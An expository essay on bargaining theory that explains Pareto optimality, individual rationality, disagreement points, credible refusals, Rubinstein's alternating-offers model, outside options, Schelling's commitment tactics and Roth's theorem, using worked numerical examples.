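# Pareto Optimality and Individual Rationality When a Party Can Refuse to Take Part

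## Why a party can reject an efficient outcome

An outcome is Pareto optimal, or efficient, when no feasible alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Economists use this criterion widely because it does not require judging whose gains matter more. But it leaves out what each party would have without a deal. A party that can walk away will compare any proposal with that alternative, and may reject an efficient proposal because it is worse. Individual rationality is the requirement that no party end up worse off than it would be without an agreement.

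Both ideas belong to bargaining theory, which covers wage talks, tariff treaties, out-of-court settlements and house sales. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) describes a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over how to do it. In Muthoo's example, Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. If Mohan offered £45,000, the sale would be as efficient as one at £60,000, because the house would go to the person who values it more and no further change could help one of them without hurting the other. Aruna would still refuse, because she would rather keep the house than sell it for less than £50,000.

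### What the parties can reach, and what one of them can refuse

The standard model comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains how to build it in steps. An analyst lists every agreement the parties could physically make, including unreasonable ones, and works out what would happen if they made none. The analyst then finds out how each party values each of these possibilities and plots the values, one axis per party. The feasible set contains all the payoff combinations the parties could reach together. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement, and the disagreement payoffs of all parties together form the disagreement point. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over tariffs, and the disagreement point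 is the pair of payoffs they get if the old tariff stays and the country remains outside the Union.

The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. With two parties it lies along the upper right edge of the feasible set, where there is no room left to move up or to the right without giving something up. (Nash's own condition is slightly weaker, since it excludes only those outcomes that both parties could improve on at once. Where the parties can divide money finely the two versions coincide, because a gain to one at no cost to the other is a gain they could share.)

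Kıbrıs points out that every outcome in the feasible set other than the disagreement point requires the consent of all the parties, while any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. Individual rationality matters because a party that would do better without the deal can reject it without anyone's permission. The usual form requires that each party get at least its disagreement payoff, and the strict form requires that each get more.

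This idea predates Nash's model. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) imagined Robinson Crusoe and Friday agreeing on a contract to exchange wages for labour. Both men would want to change most contracts chosen at random. The contracts that they would not both agree to change lie along a line, which Edgeworth named the contract curve. Only part of this curve is available to them. At one end of that part, Friday does no better than with no contract, so that "he would as soon be off with the bargain"; at the other end, Crusoe is in the same position. Contracts on the curve beyond either end are also efficient, but one of the two men would prefer no contract.

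### Payoffs and their scales

The numbers on the axes are utilities, which Nash took from the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In that theory, a person's choices among gambles reveal how strongly that person wants things. If someone is indifferent between a certain prize and a coin toss between a better prize and a worse one, the certain prize has a utility halfway between the other two. Such choices determine the person's utility scale except for its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary. If *u* represents a person's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can both represent the same temperature.

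The zero point of each party's utility scale is arbitrary, so Nash set it at the party's disagreement payoff, which makes every payoff measure the gain over no cooperation. The unit remains arbitrary. Doubling all of one party's numbers changes nothing about that party, so "she gains twice as much utility as he does" has no meaning in this theory, and neither does the sum of their utilities. This doesn't affect efficiency or individual rationality, because both compare a party's payoff only with other payoffs of the same party. Rules for choosing among efficient outcomes are much more likely to depend on the arbitrary units.

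Gambles also add points to the feasible set. Suppose two people must decide who gets a single indivisible item, worth 1 to whoever receives it and 0 to the other. Without lotteries, the only possible awards are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they may toss a coin, each has an expected utility of one half, and by varying the odds they can reach every point on the straight line between the two awards. More generally, as Peitler (2024) explains in *Rational Bargaining*, the feasible set becomes convex once every lottery over the original outcomes is feasible. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Most of the theory assumes that the feasible set is convex.

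A lottery can be feasible without being efficient. In one of Kıbrıs's scenarios, the tariff *t* runs from 0 to 1, the European Union's utility is 1 − *t*, and the candidate country's is the square root of *t*, which makes the candidate averse to risk. A coin toss between no tariff and the full tariff gives each side an expected utility of one half. A guaranteed tariff of one quarter also gives the candidate one half but gives the Union three quarters, so the toss lies well inside the frontier.

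### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben can earn 100 together. Alone, Ana earns 40 and Ben earns 10. Suppose each values money in proportion to its amount, so payoffs can be measured in money and added. The disagreement point is (40, 10), with Ana's payoff first. Every division of the full 100 is on the Pareto frontier, because giving one person more leaves the other with less. The surplus is the amount that agreement adds to the sum of the disagreement payoffs, which is 100 − 50 = 50.

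The splits (30, 70), (50, 50) and (90, 10) between Ana and Ben are all efficient. Ana refuses the first because she earns 40 by herself, and the deal would leave her with 10 less. The pair would earn twice as much together as apart, but Ana decides based on her own share. Ben would gain 60 from the first split, so he can give up part of that gain to make the offer acceptable. If he proposes (45, 55) instead, Ana has a reason to join, and the new split is just as efficient. Her ability to refuse rules out the efficient splits that give her less than 40, but the two can still cooperate on others.

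Ana must get at least 40 and Ben at least 10, which leaves at most 90 for her. The efficient splits that are also individually rational give Ana between 40 and 90, a range equal to the surplus of 50. The strict form of individual rationality would also exclude (40, 60), where Ana gains nothing by taking part, and (90, 10), where Ben gains nothing.

Usher (2010), in *Three Papers on Bargaining*, describes the same structure with an engineer and an ophthalmologist considering a joint venture, and states that the venture can be advantageous only if it brings in more than their outside incomes combined. If Ana and Ben could have earned only 45 together, no division could have given her 40 and him 10. Working apart would then have been efficient and acceptable to both, so refusing to work together would have wasted nothing.

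An outcome can also be individually rational but inefficient. At (45, 15), both parties earn more than they would alone, but 40 of the possible 100 is lost. They might end up there by spending 40 on a quarrel before settling. They might also get there by a lottery that gives them a one-in-five chance of working together and splitting the proceeds (65, 35), and otherwise leaves them working alone. Their expected payoffs are then 45 and 15. Either way, both would do better with (50, 50).

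So neither property brings the other with it. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, makes the point in a footnote to a paper whose main theorem replaces one requirement with the other in Nash's list of conditions. Roth also offers a helpful name for efficiency, "collective rationality". A pair that stops at (45, 15) has collectively left money on the table, while at (30, 70) the pair has done as well as it can and Ana, individually, has not. All the combinations occur:

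| Outcome (Ana, Ben) | Efficient? | Acceptable to Ana? | Acceptable to Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 70) | Yes | No | Yes |
| (50, 50) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (90, 10) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but he gains nothing |
| (45, 15) | No | Yes | Yes |
| (30, 20) | No | No | Yes |

"Acceptable" in this table means only that the party would not prefer to have no agreement at all. Ana may well turn down 45 on Monday in the hope of getting 60 on Tuesday, but she would refuse 30 even if she knew that no better offer was coming.

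### Three separate questions

Discussions of bargaining often conflate three questions: whether an outcome is efficient, whether each party would accept it, and which of the acceptable outcomes the parties will or should choose. Efficiency depends only on the feasible set, while acceptability also depends on the disagreement point. If Ana's solo earnings rose from 40 to 60, the frontier would not change and (50, 50) would still be efficient, but she would now refuse it. Choosing among the acceptable outcomes requires further information, such as a standard of fairness or an account of how the parties bargain.

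A mediator who tells Ana that (30, 70) is efficient therefore gives her no reason to sign. Even when every party would accept any of the possible agreements, the terms remain unsettled. In the accession example, Kıbrıs assumes that both sides prefer membership at any tariff to a breakdown in negotiations. The option to refuse then rules out no tariff, and the two sides still have to agree on one.

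That disagreement is hard to settle because any move from one efficient outcome to another that changes the payoffs makes at least one party worse off. Ben might argue for (50, 50) because the two do the work together and should take home the same amount. Ana might answer that equal treatment means equal gains over what each could earn alone, which gives (65, 35), or that shares should be proportional to solo earnings, four to one, which gives (80, 20). All three splits are efficient, and both parties would prefer any of them to working alone. Ben loses 15 in the move from the first split to the second, and another 15 in the move to the third. Neither Pareto optimality nor individual rationality provides a reason to overrule his objection.

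Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) separates the "efficiency" aspect of bargaining, the search for mutually profitable adjustments, from the "distributional" aspect, where more for one means less for the other. Schelling found "no resting place" in the distributional aspect. If Ana and Ben are about to settle at (50, 50), but each knows that Ana would accept 41 and Ben would accept 11 rather than have no deal, each can press the other to concede a little more. The same is true at almost every other point in the range. Muthoo adds that if haggling cost nothing, Aruna could go on demanding £69,000 and Mohan could go on offering £51,000 indefinitely.

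Part of the disagreement is about how to read a bargaining solution, which is a rule that selects an outcome from a feasible set, given a disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that the rule can be read as a prediction of what the parties will agree on or as a recommendation of the sort an arbitrator would make. The two can differ. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that states would all have been worse off without international communications regimes, but that there were "many points along the Pareto frontier", and that the states' relative bargaining power mainly determined who got what in disputes such as those over the radio spectrum. A state that did badly could accept this explanation and still think the allocation unfair.

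The dispute continues even among people who agree that they want a recommendation. In the earlier example of the indivisible item, Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, requires an arbitrator to toss a coin. Peitler objects that an arbitrator with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences cannot strictly prefer the toss to both of the direct awards, because the value of a lottery is an average of the values of its results. The rule that Peitler defends permits giving the item outright to either person. Peitler also notes that the American Arbitration Association, which handles commercial disputes, reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 percent of cases. The toss and both direct awards are efficient, and none of them leaves anyone below the disagreement payoff, so efficiency and individual rationality cannot settle whether the loser should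 have had a chance. It seems unlikely that any refinement of them would. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) still lists Pareto optimality among the "mostly undisputed" requirements on a solution, and presents two well-known solutions that satisfy it but often select different points.

An analyst first works out what each party would get by refusing and whether it would really refuse, and then finds the efficient outcomes that give every party at least that payoff. The parties, or an arbitrator, need both steps before they have a definite set of outcomes to choose from.

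## Working out what refusal yields and whether it is credible

The example gave Ana's disagreement payoff as 40, which is what she earns alone. A union that turns down a wage offer has no such given figure. Its members may strike while talks go on, take jobs elsewhere, or keep working under the old contract. Each option has a different payoff, and some of the payoffs also depend on what the employer does next.

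At least four quantities can serve as the disagreement payoff. A party's impasse payoff is what it receives while talks continue without agreement, such as strike pay. Its outside option is what it can get by leaving the negotiation for good, such as the wage in another job. Its security level, or maximin payoff, is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. The fourth is its payoff in the Nash equilibrium of the game that follows failed talks. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

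### A game of leaving and attacking

Suppose two parties, Row and Column, have 10 to divide if they agree. If talks fail, each either leaves or attacks without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, Row's first.

| | Column leaves | Column attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Row leaves | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row attacks | 1, −5 | −1, −6 |

Row's worst payoff is 1 if it leaves and −1 if it attacks, so it can guarantee itself 1 by leaving. Column's worst payoff is −5 if it leaves and −6 if it attacks, so it can guarantee itself only −5. The security levels are (1, −5).

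In equilibrium, by contrast, both leave and each gets 3. Row does better by leaving than by attacking, whether Column leaves (3 against 1) or attacks (1 against −1). Column also does better by leaving, whether Row leaves (3 against 2) or attacks (−5 against −6).

Suppose an arbitrator gives each party its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. With disagreement payoffs of (3, 3), the surplus is 4 and the division is (5, 5). With disagreement payoffs of (1, −5), the total is −4, so the surplus is 14, each party gains 7, and the division is (8, 2). Column has good reason to reject (8, 2), because it would get 3 if it refused and both parties then left. The division looks individually rational only when measured against the security levels.

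Column's security level is as low as −5 because it is based on the worst case, in which Row attacks even though attacking brings Row 1 instead of 3. In a game where one side's loss is always the other's gain, Row would do best for itself by hurting Column as much as possible, so the security level would be a sound forecast. Here Row would give up 2 to reduce Column's payoff by 8. Column might still plan around −5 if it knew nothing about Row's payoffs or thought Row vindictive, but otherwise the figure is far too pessimistic.

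This calculation would change if a party could commit, before talks began, to attacking if they failed. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies bargaining theory to agents too far apart to communicate, and compares the equilibrium with a disagreement point made up of threats the parties choose to improve their bargaining positions. Using the threat point assumes that a party can commit to an action it would otherwise not take once talks had failed. Treutlein doubts that this point suits people, insofar as they cannot credibly commit. Row and Column cannot commit themselves, so (3, 3) is the better estimate of what refusal yields.

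### Testing a refusal by working backwards

Row might still threaten to attack unless Column accepts 2. If Column refuses, Row has to choose between leaving and attacking, and the threat has not changed its payoff from either. Row would leave, so its threat is not credible. Column's refusal is credible because refusing gets it 3 instead of 2.

A refusal is credible if the party would carry it out when the time came, because it would then do at least as well by refusing. Analysts can test this by backward induction. They work out what the party making the last decision in the game would do, then move back to the decision before, treating the later choice as settled. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium extends the idea to games with no last decision. It requires the parties' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the parties never expect to reach.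 A subgame is everything that can follow from some point in the game.

The simplest case is the ultimatum game, in which one party proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. Suppose Ana proposes how to divide the 100. If Ben rejects her proposal, they work alone, and she earns 40 and he earns 10. Ben does better by accepting anything above 10. Ana knows this, so she offers him 10 and keeps 90, which gives her the whole surplus.

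The game has many other Nash equilibria. Ben could plan to reject anything below 60, and Ana could offer him 60, leaving herself with the 40 she would have earned anyway. Neither gains by changing plans alone. But Ana's offer depends on her believing that Ben would turn down 59 and go home with 10. If she did offer 59, he would lose 49 by sticking to his plan. Similar plans support every efficient split that gives Ana between 40 and 90, so Nash equilibrium alone does not narrow the individually rational range, whereas backward induction narrows it to one split.

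Ben is indifferent between accepting and refusing an offer of exactly 10. *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018), a set of lecture slides on microeconomic theory, deals with such a tie in a slightly longer game. If the responder rejected the offer that left him indifferent but accepted anything more, the proposer would have no best offer, because she could always lower an acceptable offer slightly and still have it accepted. So in equilibrium he accepts. If money came only in whole pennies, Ben might refuse 10, and Ana would then have to offer 10.01. In experiments, many people reject far larger sums, presumably because they care about more than the money.

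### Alternating offers

The ultimatum game favors the proposer because the other party can't make a counteroffer. Osborne next allows one. Suppose, for simplicity, that Ana and Ben get nothing without a deal. Ana proposes, Ben can refuse and make a counteroffer, and Ana can then only accept or reject it. If neither loses anything by waiting, Ben refuses any offer that gives him less than the full 100 and then demands all of it, so he now has the entire advantage.

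Usually, though, a payoff is worth less if a party has to wait for it. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of 1 received a period later, so that a party with a δ of 0.9 regards 100 tomorrow as worth 90 today. With two rounds, Ben can get 100 tomorrow by refusing, so Ana must offer him 90 now, and she keeps 10. If there is a third round, in which Ana proposes, she keeps 91. With four rounds she keeps 18.1, and with five, 83.7. Ana keeps more when she proposes last than when Ben does, but the difference shrinks as rounds are added.

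Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model removes the last word. The parties take turns to propose for as long as it takes, and get nothing if they never agree. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, survey the model and its variants. When both parties have the same δ, each proposer faces the same situation as the one before, which suggests looking for an equilibrium in which every proposer keeps the same amount, *x*. If Ben refuses Ana's offer, he becomes the proposer one period later and keeps *x*, worth δ*x* today. The least he will accept is therefore δ*x*, and Ana offers exactly that. So *x* = 100 − δ*x*, which gives

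*x* = 100 / (1 + δ).

With a δ of 0.9, Ana keeps 52.63 and Ben gets 47.37. Ben can credibly refuse 47 but not 49, because the 52.63 he would keep tomorrow is worth 47.37 to him now. They agree at once, even though the possibility of delay determines the split. As the time between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches 50–50, so the advantage of going first disappears.

It remains to show that no other equilibrium exists. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof, which the survey reproduces. Let *M* be the most, and *m* the least, that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder who refuses can hope for at most *M* next time, so he accepts anything above δ*M*, and the proposer can secure any amount below 100 − δ*M*. Hence *m* ≥ 100 − δ*M*. But the responder can also count on at least *m* next time, so he accepts nothing below δ*m*, and *M* ≤ 100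 − δ*m*. Together these inequalities give

*M* − *m* ≤ δ(*M* − *m*),

and because δ is less than 1, this can hold only if *M* and *m* are equal.

When the parties differ in patience, the more patient one gets more. If Ana's discount factor is δ_A and Ben's is δ_B, Ana as first proposer gets 100(1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Aδ_B). As offers come faster, her share of the total approaches *r*_B/(*r*_A + *r*_B), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the parties' discount rates. If Ana discounts the future at 5 percent a year and Ben at 10 percent, her share approaches two thirds. A party under pressure to settle quickly gets less, even when it has as much to gain from the deal as the other.

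The result depends on seemingly minor details. Suppose Ana proposes first and each party loses a fixed sum per period of delay instead of a fraction of its share. If Ana's cost per period is a penny lower than Ben's, she gets everything; if it is a penny higher, she gets only Ben's cost for one period. The equilibrium may also not be unique. When the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, because a day's delay costs a party less than the smallest coin. Binmore and colleagues think, as a matter of judgment, that people usually distinguish more finely between sums of money than between lengths of delay, in which case the theorem applies.

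### What an outside option adds

Suppose Ana can now leave for good, immediately after refusing one of Ben's offers, and take 40 elsewhere. If δ is 0.99, a proposer would keep 50.25 and a responder would get 49.75 without this option. When Ben offers 49.75, Ana can accept, wait a day for something worth the same, or walk out and take 40. Walking out is the worst of the three, so she would not do it. Ben can therefore ignore the option, and the terms do not change.

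If Ana's option is instead worth 60, she would rather leave than accept 49.75, so Ben has to offer her 60 when he proposes, which leaves him 40. When Ana proposes, Ben can refuse and get 40 a day later, worth 39.6 now, so she offers him 39.6 and keeps 60.4. As the loss from waiting approaches zero, both splits approach 60 for Ana and 40 for Ben, so Ana gets only the value of her option and Ben gets all the remaining surplus.

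Under what economists call the outside option principle, an outside option changes the agreement only if it is worth more than its holder would get without it, and then the holder gets only the value of the option. If both parties' options were worth more than what they would get by bargaining, no agreement could give both of them as much as refusing would.

This may seem odd after the previous examples, in which Ana's 40 entitled her to at least some claim on the surplus. The difference lies in when she can collect it. Suppose she can carry on with her own work while the talks last, and Ben with his. Their 40 and 10 are then impasse payoffs. To put them on the same footing as the 100, think of all three figures as the value of income over the whole life of the project. A delay of one period brings Ana a fraction 1 − δ of her 40, after which she can propose and keep *x*. The least she will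 accept from Ben, *y*, is therefore

*y* = (1 − δ)40 + δ*x*, or equivalently *y* − 40 = δ(*x* − 40).

Delay shrinks only the part of Ana's share above 40 and the part of Ben's share above 10. They are in effect playing Rubinstein's game over the surplus of 50. If delay shrinks the surplus only negligibly, they split it equally, so Ana gets 65 and Ben gets 35. If Ana's impasse payoff were 60, the surplus would be 30, and Ana would get 75 and Ben 25.

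| Ana's alternative | If it is an outside option | If it is an impasse payoff and Ben's is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50, 50 | 65, 35 |
| 60 | 60, 40 | 75, 25 |

Suppose Ana could work to raise her alternative from 20 to 45 before meeting Ben. If the alternative is income during the talks, she gains 12.5, because each extra unit of an impasse payoff brings its holder half a unit in the agreement. If it is a job offer that she must take or leave, she gains nothing, because an outside option brings its holder nothing until it passes 50. After that, each extra unit brings a full unit.

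### Why the parties hurry

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected these results to Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. They compared two versions of the alternating-offers game, one in which the parties are impatient and another in which they don't mind waiting but fear that negotiations will break down. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, each version's unique perfect equilibrium approaches Nash's solution, provided that the analyst chooses the proper disagreement point and a utility measure that reflects the source of the pressure.

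A breakdown of this kind is an accident that neither party chooses, such as a rival launching the same product. If it would leave Ana and Ben working alone, fear of a breakdown makes (40, 10) the right disagreement point and gives them 65 and 35. Impasse payoffs give the same division, but here Ana and Ben earn nothing while they talk. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that an analyst can read the discount rate as a chance of breakdown if both parties have the same rate and are risk-neutral. If their attitudes to risk differ, the more risk-averse party gets the smaller share.

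Most negotiations involve some of each pressure. The survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula for combining them. Let λ be the rate at which breakdowns happen, *r* a party's discount rate, and *b* what that party gets after a breakdown. If the party gets nothing while the talks continue, its disagreement payoff is

λ*b* / (λ + *r*).

The disagreement point is what breakdown would be worth to each party if it waited for breakdown to happen. If Ana and Ben share a discount rate and breakdown happens at the same rate, the disagreement point is (20, 5), the surplus is 75, and they settle at 57.5 and 42.5. If the breakdown rate is much lower than the discount rate, the disagreement point falls towards (0, 0) and the split moves back towards 50–50.

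So if Ana earns 40 alone, she could get 50 if she collects the 40 by quitting, 57.5 if she collects it after an accident, or 65 if she collects it while she waits. The survey notes that economists who model wage bargaining commonly ignore this timing and set the disagreement point at what the parties could get elsewhere. For wage bargaining during a strike, the disagreement point should be the two sides' incomes while the strike lasts.

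Even those incomes may not be fixed in advance, because a union can strike or work during the talks and an employer can lock its workers out. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) have the parties play a game in every period that passes without agreement, with payoffs given by a table like Row and Column's. They show that the negotiation can then have several perfect equilibria, partly because what each party does during a dispute can depend on what the other did earlier. So an analyst who knows the whole table may still be unable to identify a unique impasse payoff.

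### How far the outside option principle holds

In the derivation above, Ana could leave only after turning down an offer from Ben, so he always had a last chance to keep her. Shaked studied a version in which a party can instead leave after the other refuses its offer. He had in mind markets where traders make quick deals by telephone and a caller can present an offer as final and hang up. This version has several equilibria, and the responder believes the threat to hang up in only some of them. Binmore and colleagues think the original timing is closer to face-to-face bargaining, and they warn that the model is sensitive to such changes. They also find it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Selten drew strikingly different conclusions about outside options from a model that was not strictly comparable.

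When the outside option is a deal with somebody else, its value depends on how that negotiation would go. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with only one of two buyers. One values the good at *h* and the other at a smaller amount *l*. The principle predicts that patient parties will trade at a price of *h*/2 or *l*, whichever is higher, and that the buyer with the higher value will get the good. If the values are 100 and 60, the predicted price is 60. Abreu and Manea confirm this for equilibria in which the parties ignore past moves that no longer affect what they can do or gain. But if strategies may depend on the whole history, subgame perfection allows any price from 50 to 100. Abreu and Manea recover the prediction by adding further conditions, including that the seller never approaches a buyer in the hope that the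 talks will fail.

An outside option can even hurt its holder when the parties have private information. In Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a buyer who places a low value on a good can signal this by responding slowly. If the seller can leave the negotiation and sell on the open market, that signal becomes harder to send, high-value buyers no longer always accept at once, and the seller may end up with less.

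These results concern what highly rational parties could do. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested what people actually do. They compared the outside option principle, which they called "deal me out", with "split the difference", which gives each party its outside option plus half of what remains. They considered "split the difference" a common but naive use of Nash's solution. If the parties are dividing 100 and only Ana has an outside option, both rules give her 50 when the option is worth nothing. When it is worth 40, "deal me out" still gives her 50, but "split the difference" gives her 70. When it is worth 60, "deal me out" gives her 60 and "split the difference" gives her 80.

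"Deal me out" performed well against its rival. This is good evidence against the view that a party gets what it could get elsewhere plus half the surplus, but weaker evidence that the subjects reasoned backwards as in the theory. People who think an equal split is fair, and who depart from it only when a partner would otherwise leave, would reach the same agreements without any strategic calculation. Support for the principle in one bargaining procedure also does not carry over to Shaked's telephone market, where the theory does not predict a unique outcome.

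### Making a refusal credible

So far, the credibility of each refusal has depended on payoffs that the parties could not change. Schelling, in the essay that later became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked how a party could change them. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000. The buyer could make the house worth only $16,000 to him, for example by moving his business away from it, but then he would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

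Schelling's buyer instead makes a bet with a third party, in an enforceable contract, that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $18,000 would now cost him $23,000 in all. Even at $16,001 he does better by walking away, so his refusal is credible under backward induction. A forfeit of $3,000 would be too small, since he would still be willing to pay up to $17,000. Once the seller has seen the contract, he can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. If the bet works, the buyer forfeits nothing and gains $4,000.

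The third party is the weak point, because they get nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The seller can threaten to sell at that price unless the third party releases the buyer from the bet for a modest sum. The $5,000 is only a transfer, so if everyone concerned can negotiate, the range of possible prices is as wide as before. Betting with many people would make the contract harder to undo, because the seller would have to find and pay them all.

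A party can also delegate. A board of directors may authorise an agent to pay up to $16,000 and then not meet again for several months, so the agent can't go higher, however attractive the deal. Schelling describes American negotiators as stronger when an act of Congress limits what they can concede and Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. An agent with different incentives can also help. A private motorist who threatens to sue over an accident may well be bluffing, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to make its later ones believable. Delegating reduces flexibility, however. If the seller needs $17,000, the buyer's agent can't buy the house, even though both sides would have gained from the sale.

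Reputation can make a refusal credible when a party has other negotiations to protect. A union that deals with many plants can say that a concession at one would weaken it at all the others, but an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot make the same argument. Union leaders may also tell their members that $2 an hour is within reach and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less, so that accepting $1.60 could lose them their positions. Both tactics require publicity, because if the other side can keep the offers or the final terms secret, conceding does not damage a reputation and the refusal is no longer credible. A party that stakes its reputation also risks damaging it, since it may have to concede anyway.

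It is hard to establish how often negotiators do this on purpose. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic by calculation, by intuition or by accident. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he had spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote the essay, and had continually seen the idea at work there. He was an experienced participant, but he already had the idea when he went, which may have influenced what he noticed.

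The more general problem with commitment is that both parties can attempt it. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter and whose signed offers are binding. If the buyer signs for $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is in the post, there is no sale. In a model by Vincent Crawford, the parties make demands before they know how much they will lose by backing down. The survey by Binmore and colleagues reports that this can lead to impasse, and that increasing the loss from backing down need not make impasse less likely. Binmore and colleagues share Schelling's doubts about how often anyone can truly commit, so they rely on subgame perfection. If Ana could bind herself to hold out for 70 in Rubinstein's game, Ben could do no better than hold out for 30, and the same would be true of any other division.

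More recent models differ on how much waste to expect. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, follows Schelling in deriving commitment from what a party would lose by conceding, and lets the strength of each party's commitment depend on its demand. Some equilibria involve incompatible demands, delay and a concession that brings such a loss. But if the parties renegotiate any plan when both would gain by doing so, they agree at once, and as the loss from conceding becomes extremely large, the outcome approaches a single efficient division with a fixed ratio between the parties' gains. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, whose model Rasmusen summarises, assume a small chance that a party is too stubborn to back down. An ordinary party can then gain by holding out as a stubborn one would. Each side waits for the other to give in, which may delay agreement.

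## Whether rational parties must reach an efficient outcome

In models like Abreu and Gul's, holding out can be in each party's interest and still waste part of the surplus. Nash's theory rules out such waste by assuming that a bargaining solution is Pareto optimal. That assumption would be unnecessary if efficiency followed from individual rationality. If it doesn't follow, efficiency is a separate requirement on the group, and self-interested parties may fail to meet it.

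A single outcome, such as (45, 15), can be individually rational but inefficient. However, Roth proved that a rule for selecting outcomes must be efficient if it always gives every party more than its disagreement payoff and selects consistently across bargaining problems.

### Roth's theorem

Roth kept three of Nash's four conditions. Scale invariance requires that changing the units of a party's utility make no real difference to the outcome selected. Symmetry requires equal payoffs when the parties' positions are interchangeable. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that, when some outcomes become unavailable, the rule still select the same outcome as before if that outcome is still feasible and the disagreement point is the same.

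Roth replaced Pareto optimality with strict individual rationality and considered only problems in which all parties can gain at once. Nash's solution is again the only rule that meets the four conditions.

The main step is a lemma that excludes inefficient choices. Suppose a rule selected (45, 15) for Ana and Ben. Each would gain 5 over working alone, whereas at (65, 35) each would gain 25. Dividing every possible gain by five reduces the surplus from 50 to 10, as if the pair could earn only 60 together. They can still gain 5 each, since that is a fifth of 25, and every outcome in the smaller problem was already feasible in the larger one. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule must still give each of them a gain of 5.

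But dividing a party's gains by five only changes the unit. By scale invariance, the rule must now give each party 1, a fifth of the 5 it gave before. It can't give each party both 5 and 1, so it can't have selected (45, 15).

The argument works for any inefficient choice. Let *z* = (*z*₁, *z*₂) be the gains the rule selects, and let *t* = (*t*₁, *t*₂) be a feasible alternative that is better for one party and no worse for the other. Multiply all the first party's gains by *a* = *z*₁/*t*₁ and all the second party's gains by *b* = *z*₂/*t*₂. Neither factor is above 1, and at least one is below 1. This rescaling moves *t* to *z*, so *z* is still available. Independence therefore requires the rule to select *z*. But scale invariance requires it to select (*az*₁, *bz*₂), which differs from *z* because both gains are positive and at least one has shrunk.

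The proof works only if the shrunken set lies inside the original one. It does for Ana and Ben, who can always throw money away, but not for every feasible set. Roth therefore first adds every outcome that leaves no party below its disagreement payoff and gives no party more than it gets at some feasible outcome. These additions do not change the frontier. The rule must select a point on the frontier of the enlarged set, and since that point was also in the original set, independence requires the rule to select it there too.

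Symmetry plays no part in the lemma. A rule that favours one party must also be efficient if it meets the other three conditions.

### What the consistency conditions contribute

Self-interest alone does not produce this result. A quarrelsome pair might always waste four fifths of what they would gain under Nash's solution. In Ana and Ben's position, they would gain 5 each. Both always gain something, and their behaviour satisfies symmetry and scale invariance. It violates only independence of irrelevant alternatives, because if the surplus shrank to 10, they would gain 1 each although 5 each would still be available.

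A second pair might stop bargaining once each has gained 5, or settle for the largest equal gain if they can't both gain 5. When the parties can throw money away, this behaviour satisfies independence, but it violates scale invariance because a gain of 5 refers to a different outcome when the units change. Both pairs are inefficient, even though every party does better than by refusing.

Independence is a natural requirement for one person's choices. Someone whose favourite dish on the menu is the soup should still order it when the kitchen runs out of fish. Two people with opposed interests have no common favourite, and they may well quarrel more when there is more to divide. Scale invariance is also a stronger assumption than it looks, since it treats a surplus of 10 and a surplus of 50 as the same problem in different units. An arbitrator could reasonably accept both conditions as standards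 for a good rule, but they need separate evidence as descriptions of how people bargain. A single negotiation could not provide that evidence, because Roth's contradiction appears only when the same rule applies to two problems.

The proof also depends on the strict form of individual rationality. If the rule selects the disagreement point, both gains are zero, and a fraction of zero is zero, so no contradiction arises. *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution with continuity and almost no individual rationality* (Nakamura, 2023) describes a later theorem of Roth's, from 1979, that uses the weak form. Exactly two rules then remain: Nash's solution and the rule that always selects the disagreement point. The second rule, under which the parties never agree on anything, therefore meets the weak form of individual rationality and all of Nash's conditions except efficiency.

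No rule between the two meets these conditions. Suppose a rule selects the disagreement point in one problem where the parties could move away from it in any direction, for better or worse. A change of units can enlarge that problem until it contains any other problem with the same disagreement point. By scale invariance, the rule still selects the disagreement point in the enlarged problem, and by independence it also does so in the other problem.

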